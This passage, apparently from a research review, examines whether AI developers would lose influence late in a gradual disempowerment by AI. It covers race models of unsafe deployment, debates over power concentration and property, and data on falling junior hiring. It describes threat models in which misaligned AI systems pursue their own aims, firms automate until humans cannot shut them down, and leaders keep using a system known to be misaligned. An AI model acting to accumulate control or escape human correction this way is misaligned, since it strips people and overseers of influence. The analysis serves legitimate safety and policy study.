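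In an example with invented numbers, deploying costs 10 and has an 80% chance of being safe, an unsafe deployment causes each player a loss of 100, and the winner takes the whole prize. A competitor prefers leading to following once the prize is worth more than 12.5. Leading has a positive expected payoff only above 37.5, and a planner who counted both players' losses would deploy only above 62.5. If the prize is worth 30, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower 20, so each rushes to lead. Raising the loss from an unsafe deployment to 1,000 does not change the 12.5 threshold. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

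Worry about safety can speed up the race. A company that believes its own system would be safer than its rival's has an extra motive to deploy first, which is to protect the world from the rival's system. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium". Suppose, in the same example, the company rates its own chance of safety at 80% and the rival's at 60%. The premium is then 20 units, and the company would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan finds this motive in Amodei's argument that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's standards, and in Musk's account of why he started xAI.

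Tan's result depends on the follower facing the same danger as the leader, which requires the rival to deploy if the first company waits. If both waited, neither would face the ruin yet. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given because his race has already begun. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the moment before the race starts, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. In both models, a big enough shared disaster can stop people who still expect each other to hold back. The models differ on whether the AI industry is in that position, and Tan's version fits what people inside the companies tend to believe about their rivals.

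Tan's remedies change what the leader stands to gain or lose. One is to share the prize, though in the example above the follower would have to receive 40% of it before the companies waited as long as the planner would. The other is to make a company deposit money before it deploys, and keep the deposit if the company deploys without independent safety certification. Tan admits that the ideal deposit, twice the loss from global ruin, is impossible, but a smaller one would still help. A deposit would suit a late harm particularly well because it replaces a loss in year 30 with one today. But certification might not prevent gradual disempowerment, since a system that handles insurance claims could pass every safety test and still contribute to it.

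### Whether any model dates the harm by group

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) models an economy in which the share of labour income that people receive falls towards zero as AI does more of the work, and power passes to whoever controls the AI. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) models traditional capital owners losing economic control along with workers, with the loss accelerating and later levelling off. This suggests that the software owner cannot count on her wealth to preserve her influence, but the model does not show whether she or the claims handler loses influence first.

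| Model | Who decides | Who bears the harm | Timing of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | A planner | Everyone | The same for everyone |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | A planner | Everyone | At takeover or decades later, the same for everyone |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Firms, compared with a planner | One household that stands for society | A random date |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | One developer, compared with a planner | Identical households | Short run and long run |
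| Tan | Two competitors | Both equally | When a misaligned system is deployed |
| *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* | Nobody | Workers, while owners gain | As AI replaces labour, with no years |
| *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* | Nobody | Workers and traditional owners | One curve for both |

None of these models gives workers, voters, rival owners and developers separate dates for their losses. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* comes closest, because its owners gain while workers lose, but it has no later stage in which the owners lose too. So no formal model yet supports the order of losses assumed by the argument that the cost reaches developers too late. The main support for that order is informal reasoning like Grace and Krueger's.

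Tan says that exposure probably differs between players and leaves this to future work. In a rough extension of his equations, the follower suffers the ruin at once, at a cost of 100, and the leader suffers it thirty years later, which counts as about 22 at a 5% discount rate. The ruin terms no longer cancel, and the difference favours the leader by about 16 units, more than the whole cost of deploying. This suggests the leader would again go ahead for a worthless prize, because winning the race would itself postpone the harm. The founder and the software owner in the earlier example are in roughly these positions.

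A fuller model would also have to let the people who lose influence early respond. Voters who could still tax or break up the company might make the founder's loss come decades earlier, and a founder who expected that would have a reason to stop much sooner.

### Children, strangers and the wish to stay in control

Many founders have children, and most parents do not treat harm to their children as distant. In the worked example, a loss of 400 units could represent harm to the founder and three children he values as much as himself, and he stops at year 30. If he does not discount harm to his children, one child is enough to make him stop, because that child's expected loss of 10 units exceeds the gain of 7.9.

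Two things weaken this reply. The founder's children will probably inherit his shares, so if owners keep their influence longer than other people, his children will too. The founder's belief that rivals will go ahead anyway weakens the reply more. If he thinks that holding back would lower the risk only from 10% to 8%, the expected loss he can prevent, for himself and the child together, falls from about 12 units to 2.4. He can love his child and still see no point in stopping. Under Tan's saviour premium, he could even decide to move faster for the child's sake.

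People usually care less about strangers than about themselves. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* describes a classroom exercise in which students imagine cutting off a fingertip while watching news of an earthquake that has killed 100,000 people in an unfamiliar country. The students admit that if they then rang their mother and she asked what was wrong, they would tell her about the finger. People who worry enough about AI to found a safety-minded company may well care more about strangers than those students do. But in Grace's example, even someone who values humanity a great deal goes ahead, because his decision seems to risk so little of it.

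Founders may also care more about influence than money. Davidson suggested, though only when arguing the other side, that elites would feel little urgency about a loss that leaves them alive and comfortable. This may be wrong about people who have spent their lives trying to shape the future. Someone who would hate to become a figurehead might put the loss at well over the 350 units that would be enough to make him stop at year 30.

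The same desire also gives him a reason to race, because a founder who holds back may lose his influence to a competitor within a few years. If holding back carried a 50% chance of losing 100 units of influence in year 4, the expected discounted loss would be about 41 units, against 2.2 for the loss to AI in year 30. Musk has described his own choice in similar terms. After years of "dragging my feet" on AI, he concluded that it was happening with or without him and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He added that even if it turned out badly for humanity, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Founders like him would hold back to protect their influence only if they expected to lose it to AI sooner than to each other.

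Incentives may not be the main reason AI developers accept such risks. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that incentives are part of the story but considers such explanations overdone. It points to engineers who harmed themselves with their own inventions, such as Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer killed by one of his engines in 1930. The danger to himself was immediate, and it did not make him careful enough. The article suggests that many people in AI may have grown used to extreme risk, are attached to an optimistic idea about how to solve the problem, or do not fully believe the dangers they describe. Bridge engineers, by comparison, aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years.

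A founder who puts the risk at 10% in interviews but acts as if it were 1% faces an expected loss of only 0.9 units in the year 2 case. He would go ahead whether the loss came in two years or in thirty, and the timing would not affect his decision until he believed the 10% figure. This weakens the late-cost argument as an explanation of what developers do now, though it doesn't help the shared-fate argument either.

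## Whether AI developers lose influence last, first or never

According to the late-cost argument, founders wouldn't lose their own influence for decades. Davidson doubts they would lose it at all if AI systems did what their owners wanted, while other writers describe developers losing control inside their own companies before most customers notice anything. "Developers" also includes both engineers and investors, and AI that does research well threatens an engineer's job long before it threatens an investor's shares.

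### Why owners might never lose influence

Davidson expects human owners to keep earning income from capital after human wages end. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he also considers a world in which AI systems earn wages. Anyone with enough computing power could make more AI workers, so competition should push their pay down to roughly the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. If that failed, governments could tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people.

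One reply was that, by the same reasoning, no company could ever grow, because competition would make its costs equal to its revenue, and monkeys could safely ignore the human economy, because humans would breed until they were poor. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and build lasting advantages. Davidson accepted that AI wages would probably not fall all the way to the limit, but he expected them to come close. He added that no part of the human economy exists to supply monkeys, whereas an AI economy would still supply people. It would do so only while AI systems kept working for people, which is the point in dispute.

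He also doubts that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the head of an AI company would lose power, again because they would have truthful AI advisers and few people to bargain with. He suggests that even if economic or military competition became fierce, they could wait in a bunker or survive as brain scans, and afterwards control whatever their AI delegates had won.

Davidson thinks everyone could lose influence even after developers had solved alignment, but he guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The figure comes from rough notes he wrote after a couple of days' reading, and no calculation supports it. It would still change a founder's calculation. If power concentration had a 20% chance, there would be a 2% chance that everyone, including the founder, would lose influence over an aligned AI economy. In the earlier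 worked example, lowering the chance of a loss in year 30 from 10% to 2% cuts the expected loss from 2.2 units to about 0.4, compared with a gain of 7.9.

On this account, a founder has good selfish reasons to solve misalignment, which could ruin him, but hardly any to prevent power concentration, which might leave him among the few people in charge. Solving misalignment could even make power concentration worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that a few people in control of fully aligned AGI could take over covertly or persuade a population to accept them as leaders, and that probably nobody can be trusted with so much power. In that case, the retired teacher would have more to fear from a founder whose systems obeyed him perfectly.

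Davidson's picture relies on the idea that when citizens lose influence, someone else gains it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that control is not always zero-sum and that several parties can lose it at once. In the 2025 survey it cites, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so a failure in their services could hit many firms at the same time. A founder whose model failed inside thousands of insurers, banks and ministries would not gain the control those institutions lost.

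### Which owners would keep it

Most shareholders are not AI developers, so shareholders could keep their influence even if a particular founder lost theirs. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the fullest account of who would own what.

In the past, the rich could not pull ahead without limit by investing more, because extra capital earned less and less while making each worker more valuable. A worker with two hands, for example, has little use for a third hammer. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that full automation would remove this limit, because robots could use the extra hammers. Without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when the change came, or to their heirs, and among them to those who saved the most and invested for the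 long run.

Income and wealth are already very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. It is probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, of which the richest 1% of households own 54% and the poorer half own 1%. The highest figure on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns after full automation, Trammell and Patel think the figure for income might settle at around 0.95. They expect the rich to save at higher rates and earn higher returns than everyone else.

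Founders and early staff look well placed to keep their influence, because they hold shares in young private companies that ordinary savers cannot buy. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. But Trammell and Patel add in a footnote that the developers of a new technology usually do not keep most of the profits it creates. Most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who bought and sold the goods the railways carried. Developers still tend to get more than the average firm.

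Trammell and Patel's rule for who ends up with the most wealth also fits most founders badly. Over a long enough period, the winners are those who take enough risk to keep growing but not enough to go bust. A founder with nearly all his wealth in one AI company is taking far more risk than that. He might become the richest person alive, or he might lose his fortune. Founding a new company would not help him recover, since Trammell and Patel expect the entrepreneurs of an automated economy to be machines that somebody already owns. A rich investor who holds a little of every AI company is more likely to keep influence permanently.

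Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, does not believe in this world. In his reply, *AI and the Human Condition*, he finds it odd that AI could become so capable yet still answer to people under the property law of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that nobody would control such systems. If abundance did arrive, he would expect ideas about property to change considerably. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that economic arguments about AI often leave their main assumptions unstated, and that some of these are false or even absurd.

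Trammell and Patel assume that AI will keep serving whoever holds legal title. If Thompson is right to doubt this, the shared-fate argument regains some strength, because a founder's billions would protect him no better than the teacher's pension protects the teacher. But Thompson doesn't say when legal title would stop mattering, so a founder could agree with him and still expect his wealth to protect him for another thirty years.

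In episode 48 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Guive Assadi proposes giving AI systems property rights of their own. Humans might then live entirely on income from what they owned, even if no AI wanted to hire them, because AI systems that seized human property might damage the capital markets they relied on themselves. This could work even if the AI systems didn't care about people, but only if seizing human property would alarm other owners. That isn't certain, because governments have often taken land from one class while leaving other property alone. Even if the protection held, it would cover only wealth, and a person with a secure income might still have no influence.

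### The landed aristocracy

Kulveit answered Davidson partly by citing an essay by AI researcher Beren Millidge about the landowning aristocracy, which once seemed impossible to dislodge. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics. Factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment, so the people with capital should have gained the most. Yet within 100 to 200 years the aristocracy had shrunk to a minor force at best, violently in many countries and peacefully in others.

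Millidge explains this partly by a change in what counted as capital. A landlord knew what a field would yield and could set a rent that took nearly all of the tenant's surplus. He knew much less about what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept most of the surplus. Owning a little of everything would have protected landlords, but most of the growth went to new firms, so investors in established firms missed it. Many new firms needed little outside money, because an owner who borrowed enough to build one mill could pay for the next from its profits. Index funds have the same weakness today, because nobody can buy a share of every start-up.

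Small leaks add up when capital turns over many times. Suppose the original owners capture 99% of the value each time the economy replaces its capital, and newcomers take 1%. The owners' share halves after about 69 rounds. If newcomers take 10%, it halves after seven rounds, and if they take half, the original owners have about 0.1% left after ten. Fast growth shortens each round. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that GPUs, the chips that run AI, lose 30% of their value a year, which means half in about two years. With two-year rounds and a 10% leak, the original owners would hold less than half of the economy after about fourteen years. (The leak rates are invented. Millidge thinks that incumbents keep less than half of new value today.)

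In this comparison, AI developers are the industrialists, because they own the new kind of capital. The aristocrats are people like the software owner, whose assets come from the old economy. The comparison implies that developers are at risk only when something newer displaces what they own. Millidge expects that to be AI systems that trade, copy themselves and keep what they earn, though he sees little commercial reason to build them instead of systems that follow instructions. One reader disagreed, arguing that an employee who can pursue a goal for a year is worth more than one who needs new instructions every day.

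Davidson's objection applies here too. Competition does not obviously require AI to own anything, because a company could compete just as hard by letting its AI make as much money as possible without human oversight and then paying the profits to its shareholders. Another reader imagined an Industrial Revolution in which aristocrats' share of the capital came with an equal share of industrialists and workers wholly devoted to them. Those aristocrats would have kept their position. If AI developers solve alignment cheaply, future owners will have such servants, and the analogy fails. If new founders keep displacing old ones, humanity's share never falls, but any particular founder's share does, and he has no selfish reason to care whether he loses it to a person or an AI.

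Some readers also doubted the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, with more than enough to live without working. Others replied that this counts only the families that survived. Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles in the 18th century, many of them in Poland and Spain, out of 170 to 190 million people, while England and Scotland had only about 320 peers in 1707. Revolutions and land reform destroyed many noble families elsewhere, and neither side had figures for what happened to a typical family.

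Both versions of the history suggest that the force of the shared-fate argument depends on how much a founder expects to lose. The nobles who lost most were dispossessed by revolutionaries, and a founder who expected that might well slow down. But British dukes' families often lost their political power and kept their houses. Millidge thinks it is probably better to be a minor rich person now than a powerful lord several centuries ago, and he expects people to live very well even as their share of the economy shrinks towards nothing. A founder who expected his grandchildren to live like that would be unlikely to close his company for their sake.

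### Formal power and real power

Kulveit doubts that formal authority would remain real authority. His example is the British tax office, which is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs and descends from bodies that collected customs for the king from about the 13th century. The early kings had a great deal of say over those taxes and could spend the proceeds, while the present king has almost no say over taxes.

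A founder could gradually lose control of his company in the same way. Kulveit thinks it is a mistake to imagine dozens of people controlling states and large companies, since the person nominally in charge is often closer to a servant of the institution. A chief executive who stopped pursuing growth would soon have to answer to his board. If the company's AI systems serve the company rather than him, and it needs him less each year, he may end up approving whatever they propose.

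Calling an AI "aligned" leaves open whom it obeys. Kulveit says that if a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, officials gradually end up just approving the systems' decisions. If the systems serve the president personally, he says, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asked why officials would not notice the problem and change the systems' goals, and why an AI that served the state would not pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

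Private wealth could escape human influence more easily, because a living owner might choose to hand over control. Suppose a rich man sets up a foundation to advance science and puts AI systems in charge because he expects human trustees to be less reliable. The foundation keeps its patents and reinvests the income. The AI systems do exactly what he asked, and nobody would call them misaligned. But after his death, no human receives the money or decides how to use it, and perhaps he couldn't regain control even while alive if he changed his mind. A few hundred donors like him could move a good deal of the economy out of human hands, though a government could presumably still amend the law on foundations.

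Owners also depend on the state more than they tend to notice. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the 2025 paper, argues that this dependence grows when wages end, because nobody can then earn back what they lose. The retired teacher is already in that position with his pension. A founder in an automated economy would be too, with much more money, because his shares are worth something only if courts and police enforce his claim to them. Unlike the teacher, he has some protection because the state relies on his product. He should therefore lose influence later than the teacher, and Duvenaud's argument gives him no reason to expect that loss soon.

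Duvenaud had another doubt about ownership, which was that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI when he wrote, however good their advice. A commenter in the thread replied that the same rules shut out AI systems at least as firmly, so they would concentrate wealth among the humans who are allowed to invest. If so, developers gain from the rules that worried Duvenaud.

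Powerful people can also lose influence when others shape their beliefs. Kulveit claims that people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous accounts, often living off the income from their posts, affect what Elon Musk thinks, even though he is more than ten million times richer than they are. On this view, an AI that wrote most of what a founder read could shape what the founder wanted without owning anything. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI, and that an idea bad enough to ruin Musk's judgement would also make him lose influence over others.

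Kulveit's other royal example, a country where much happens in the king's name, drew a sharper reply: kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and his son had to accept new limits when he regained the throne. James II tried to rule against Parliament and lost his crown to a successor who agreed to give up most royal powers. After the American and French revolutions, British kings gave up the rest at Parliament's request. The critic argued that the closest parallel would be AI systems seizing some countries by force while others surrendered, which is the older picture of a sudden takeover.

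Another reader pointed out that medieval kings never held as much power as they claimed. The royal court survived because it settled disputes between great landowners, who could remove an unpopular king. When later kings gathered nearly absolute power, the old reason for having them disappeared. This history should not reassure developers, because a chief executive is useful to investors and staff for settling their disputes, and an AI could take over that role as easily as a parliament could.

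Kings and nobles sometimes gave way because writers had persuaded them. The critic who pointed to the violence thought this was a better comparison for gradual disempowerment, but he doubted it would happen again. The French court put up with Voltaire's opinions because he was wittier than the few writers who flattered it. If AI can make any message engaging, a side with 1% of the writers might keep its audience even if the other side had 99%, and people would choose the message they liked better. Founders could then surround themselves with excellent flatterers, which would help them stay confident, though they might still lose control.

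If Kulveit is right, a founder loses power without any single event he could foresee and fear, like the founder in the earlier scenario who could not name the month he lost control. If Kulveit's critics are right, the founder loses power in a struggle. The shared-fate argument is stronger in that case, because he might see the struggle coming and fear it. But fear might not lead him to stop the disempowerment. Rulers who see a struggle coming usually fight to stay in power, as Charles I did when he raised an army.

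### When control slips inside the company

AI developers automate their own work early, so their staff feel the effects early. Altman has set 2028 as the target for fully automated AI research at OpenAI. If a researcher costs $5,000 a month and an equally able AI worker costs $1,000, a company that spends $10,000 on one researcher and five AI workers gets the output of six people. A rival that spends the same on AI alone gets the output of ten. Investors will favour the rival, even if both companies' AI is perfectly aligned. An engineer who built a claims-handling system could lose her job in the same year as the claims handlers it replaces.

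Her departure also matters to other people, because staff can resign, refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and the more of them a project needs, the harder it is to do something shameful in secret. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described what might follow in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. Companies with the best AI would pull ahead of the others as though they had suddenly hired millions of efficient workers. Inside those companies, AI systems loyal to a few leaders would replace employees, and factions would fight over who gets to be at the top. At the extreme, a handful of people would decide the political questions that matter.

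Hadshar considers the objection that nearly everyone would lose from gradual disempowerment, including some present elites and the staff of AI companies that fall behind, so they ought to prevent it. One of her answers is that very high returns on capital could make many of those elites richer and less inclined to resist. An investor in the second-best AI company, for example, might lose his influence while his portfolio triples. The objection depends on people like him resisting, because they are among the best placed to do so.

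A company with few staff is also easier to seize. A government that nationalised an AI company now would need its researchers to keep coming to work. Once AI did the research, the government would need only the computers and the few people with access to them, and a small group is easier to threaten or bribe than several thousand employees. The founder could therefore lose control to officials even if the AI were aligned. A hostile faction on the board or a rogue AI could also take over the company more easily.

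A founder who feared nationalisation might hold back, since governments have most reason to seize the leading company. He could also befriend the government or race to become indispensable to it. Fear of nationalisation gives him a reason to care who controls AI, but not obviously a reason to care how it affects workers such as claims handlers.

In fictional scenarios, the loss of influence often happens inside the AI company. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows an invented company that uses AI to build better AI until most of its researchers can no longer contribute. The company then finds signs that its newest system is misaligned. In one ending, its leaders and the officials who oversee them keep using the system and lose everything along with everyone else. In the other, they slow down, and a small committee ends up with enormous power. In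 both endings, the researchers lose their usefulness first, and the leaders do not lose control much before the public does.

In Andrew Critch's 2021 "production web" scenario, firms automate their management one after another because automated firms negotiate and build faster, and soon they trade mainly with each other. No villain or single leading company drives the process. By the time people are sure that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms too much to shut them down. Managers in such a story give up their influence before their customers do. Because their companies keep growing, outsiders would not see this as a loss, and the managers might not either.

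| Person in an AI company | What the influence rests on | What could end it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | Skills the company needs | AI that does the research | Around the same time as office workers |
| Founder of a company that falls behind | Control of the company | A stronger rival | Possibly within a few years |
| Founder of the leading company | Control of the company and its systems | Officials, rivals, or AI he cannot check | Early, late or never |
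| Early investor with wide holdings | Wealth that the law protects | Collapse or rewriting of property rights | Late or never |

The timings are only a rough reading of the arguments, but they suggest that the shared-fate argument is best aimed at engineers, who stand to lose influence early while companies still need their work. Several hundred resignations could delay a project, though one would change little. Losing influence could restrain founders only if they noticed it, and a founder who lets AI choose research projects may believe he can overrule it for some time after he no longer can.

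### How much depends on misalignment

Krueger's bargain, in which a founder enjoys a hundred good years and then lets his AI take over, is attractive only if he would have to give up a lot to keep control. Others in the same debate tried to work out how much keeping control would set a team back by imagining two competing teams. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives its AI the same instruction, on the condition that the team's people stay in charge. If the condition slows B's AI down, A wins, but its people are no longer in charge.

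A sceptic answered that B's AI can move as fast as A's by competing in the same way, with no human approving each step, and letting B's people decide at the end how to use the winnings. Keeping them alive in the meantime would be cheap, since food for everyone on Earth costs about 1% of world output. On this view, if B's AI is aligned, B gives up almost nothing and some founders keep their influence permanently.

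The calculation changes if B first has to make its AI trustworthy. The sceptic supposed that B might be anywhere from three months ahead to three months behind, that the work would take a month, and that it would succeed half the time. After the month's delay, B still finishes first in a third of cases, and in half of those its AI serves it properly. B's chance of winning and staying in charge is therefore one in six, compared with one in two if alignment took no time and always succeeded. A founder might find those odds alarming, but he would face them only once.

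Much of the disagreement over whether AI developers lose influence is about whether keeping AI under control sets a developer back once or every year. If it does so every year, cautious developers cannot keep up with less cautious rivals. A company that falls 10% further behind its rival each year has less than half its original size relative to that rival after seven years, and about an eighth after twenty. Even a company whose AI is safe would have to keep checking it, because each new version might be different, and rivals that skipped the checks would gain each time.

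In Davidson's best attempt at a story in which everyone loses influence, about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs sell systems that are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. People have to keep using these systems to compete, but they get only a little of the value, and more than 99% goes to whatever the systems happen to want. The belief that AI deserves to inherit the future spreads, partly because it excuses what people are already doing. Developers are in no better position than their customers in this story, because founders also have to use the systems to stay in business.

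He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, partly because cultures often change radically when an older generation dies, and this time the older generation would not die. Someone in the thread replied that old people usually lose their influence well before death, as they stop working and lose touch with decision-makers. A founder who lost his influence like that would have a comfortable income, respectful visitors and systems that still requested his approval. Some founders would hate this, and others might consider it a reasonable retirement.

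## Who has lost influence so far

The argument that developers will feel the effects of disempowerment too late to stop it assumes that workers, citizens and rival firms lose influence well before developers do. By the end of 2026, economists have good data on only one of these groups, young people looking for their first office jobs, and they disagree about whether AI is to blame for their difficulties. Most of the evidence about the other groups concerns money, which is a poor guide to influence. For example, the retired teacher in the earlier scenario grew richer while his vote came to matter less.

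### Fewer first jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at the same set of firms, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and divided them into fifths.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. There was no comparable shortfall among experienced workers in the same occupations.

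Total employment has held up, however. It rose by about 6% across the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among 22- to 25-year-olds it fell by only 2%. For every 1,000 people of that age who had jobs in November 2022, the number working in the two most exposed fifths fell from about 570 to about 507, while the number in other occupations rose from about 430 to about 473. Some of the young people in work were presumably doing jobs they would not have chosen.

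Employers have mostly done this by hiring fewer young people, not by letting more of them go. The rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen since 2022, by at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least. In the earlier scenario, the claims handler lost her bargaining power and then her job. If the payroll pattern holds in insurance, she is more likely to keep her job until she retires and then not be replaced.

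When a company closes a department, its staff can negotiate, strike or contact the local newspaper. People who were never offered a job have no employer to bargain with, nobody organises them to protest, and they often can't tell whether AI had anything to do with it. Young people who do have jobs may have lost some bargaining power too, because a threat to leave means little when few companies are hiring. But hiring has also slowed in the occupations least exposed to AI, so AI cannot be the whole reason for the slowdown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have adjusted the number of people they employ, while base pay has barely moved.

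Their best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on the tasks people bring to its model, Claude, and on whether they ask it to do the work or to help them do it. In occupations where people mostly hand the work over, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has grown about 10 percentage points more slowly for each standard deviation (a measure of how widely occupations differ). Where people mostly use Claude as a helper, there is no such pattern, and employment of workers over 40 has grown slightly faster. The data cover one company's users, and Claude itself classified how they used it.

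ADP's records also overrepresent large firms, and the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers is wider in them than in national surveys. But *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a working paper on the US Census Bureau's website, finds a similar fall in government records. Employment among 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed combinations of industry and state fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, again mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

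### AI or working from home

Many of the occupations most exposed to AI also moved to working from home during the pandemic. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that economists have blamed AI for many of the effects of remote work. Their data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for exposure to both AI and remote work, while electricians and janitors rank near the bottom for both. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical.

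Remote work and AI each seem to explain the decline in junior hiring when considered separately. By 2025, the junior share of new hires had fallen by about 5 percentage points in occupations highly exposed to either one, relative to occupations with low exposure. When Lambert and Schindler put both into the same model, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms offering remote or hybrid work in their 2021 and 2022 job advertisements went on to hire relatively fewer juniors than similar firms that did not.

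Their explanation is that firms hire trainees partly for the experienced workers they will become. To take invented numbers, suppose an experienced worker is worth 100 units to an employer, while a trainee at first only earns back her wage. She takes three years on average to become experienced, has a 15% chance each year of leaving first, and the employer discounts the future at 5% a year. By their formula, hiring her is worth 62.5 units. If she works from home, learns less from her colleagues and needs five years, that falls to 50. If she still needs three years, but AI does her routine work so cheaply that she costs the firm 5 units a year more than she brings in, it falls to about 53. In both cases the employer hires fewer trainees, and the hiring figures would look much the same.

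Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also blame remote work, which they estimate explains 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates (*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, Liberty Street Economics, 2026). The Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to fall about six months before the release of ChatGPT (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job*, Oregon Public Broadcasting, 2026).

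Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested rival explanations on their own data. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew 18 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth.

| What the estimate allows for | Shortfall in the most exposed fifth |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9 points |
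| Remote work, graduates and interest rates together | 8 points |

The last estimate is not statistically significant. Its margin of error runs from a shortfall of 19 points to an advantage of about 3, so it is consistent with AI having had no effect. But controlling for education may remove part of AI's effect, because AI may be best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. Remote work also does not obviously explain why the losses are greatest where people hand their tasks over to Claude. Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025, whereas the gap in the payroll records was still widening in June 2026.

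If AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether, more of them should be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this in a large US household survey for June, July and August 2026, when unemployment among new graduates is especially high. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Including people who said they wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

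The payroll study and the household survey can both be right. A graduate who hoped to become an analyst and now works in a garden centre is missing from the exposed occupations but is not unemployed. She has an income, perhaps a decent one, but she has lost the first step towards a job where other people would have to take notice of her opinion. This loss of future influence would take ten or twenty years to show up anywhere.

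Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers, probably mostly chief executives, at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. On average, the managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, with a larger reduction for beginners than for experienced staff. Rost and Stephany had predicted that demand for experienced staff would rise because firms would want them to supervise the AI, but the managers expected to hire fewer of them too.

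Their survey also included an experiment in which some managers imagined needing extra capacity for standardised tasks and others for work requiring judgement. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Managers may not do what they predict, and large firms are overrepresented in the survey. The result still suggests that beginners are safer where their work is difficult, though this protection will shrink if AI gets better at such work.

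### A smaller share of a growing economy

American workers as a group are earning more but receiving a smaller share of what they produce. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), hourly pay in businesses outside farming rose 1.0% after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose 2.1%. Labour's share of output was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

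Relative disempowerment would lower labour's share of income, but so would many other things. That share was falling long before anyone sold generative AI, and the Bureau does not name a cause for the latest fall. The measure combines the pay of AI engineers and claims handlers, so it cannot show which workers are losing. The 53.0% figure is also preliminary. The Bureau first reported 52.8% for the second quarter, then a record low, and later revised it upward, so a difference of a few tenths of a point means very little.

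Workers in Britain went through a similar period between about 1790 and 1830, when output per worker rose quickly while real wages stagnated. Historians call this Engels' Pause. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use it as a warning that new jobs may arrive too late for the people who lost the old ones. Power looms made hand-weavers poorer because the weavers lacked the bargaining power to claim any of the gains. Displaced workers eventually found jobs in the factories, which needed them. If AI produces another pause, it might last as long as a founder's entire career, and the new industry may not need people when it ends.

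### What citizens have lost

Workers may appear to lose influence first partly because economists can count their jobs in monthly payroll records, while nobody publishes a measure of how much influence a vote carries. For citizens, the best available check is whether governments still need the taxes people pay on their work, since the worry is that citizens will start to lose influence over the state when that need disappears.

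Irwin and colleagues take a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government could raise by taxing labour, as a share of national income:

Maximum labour tax revenue = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

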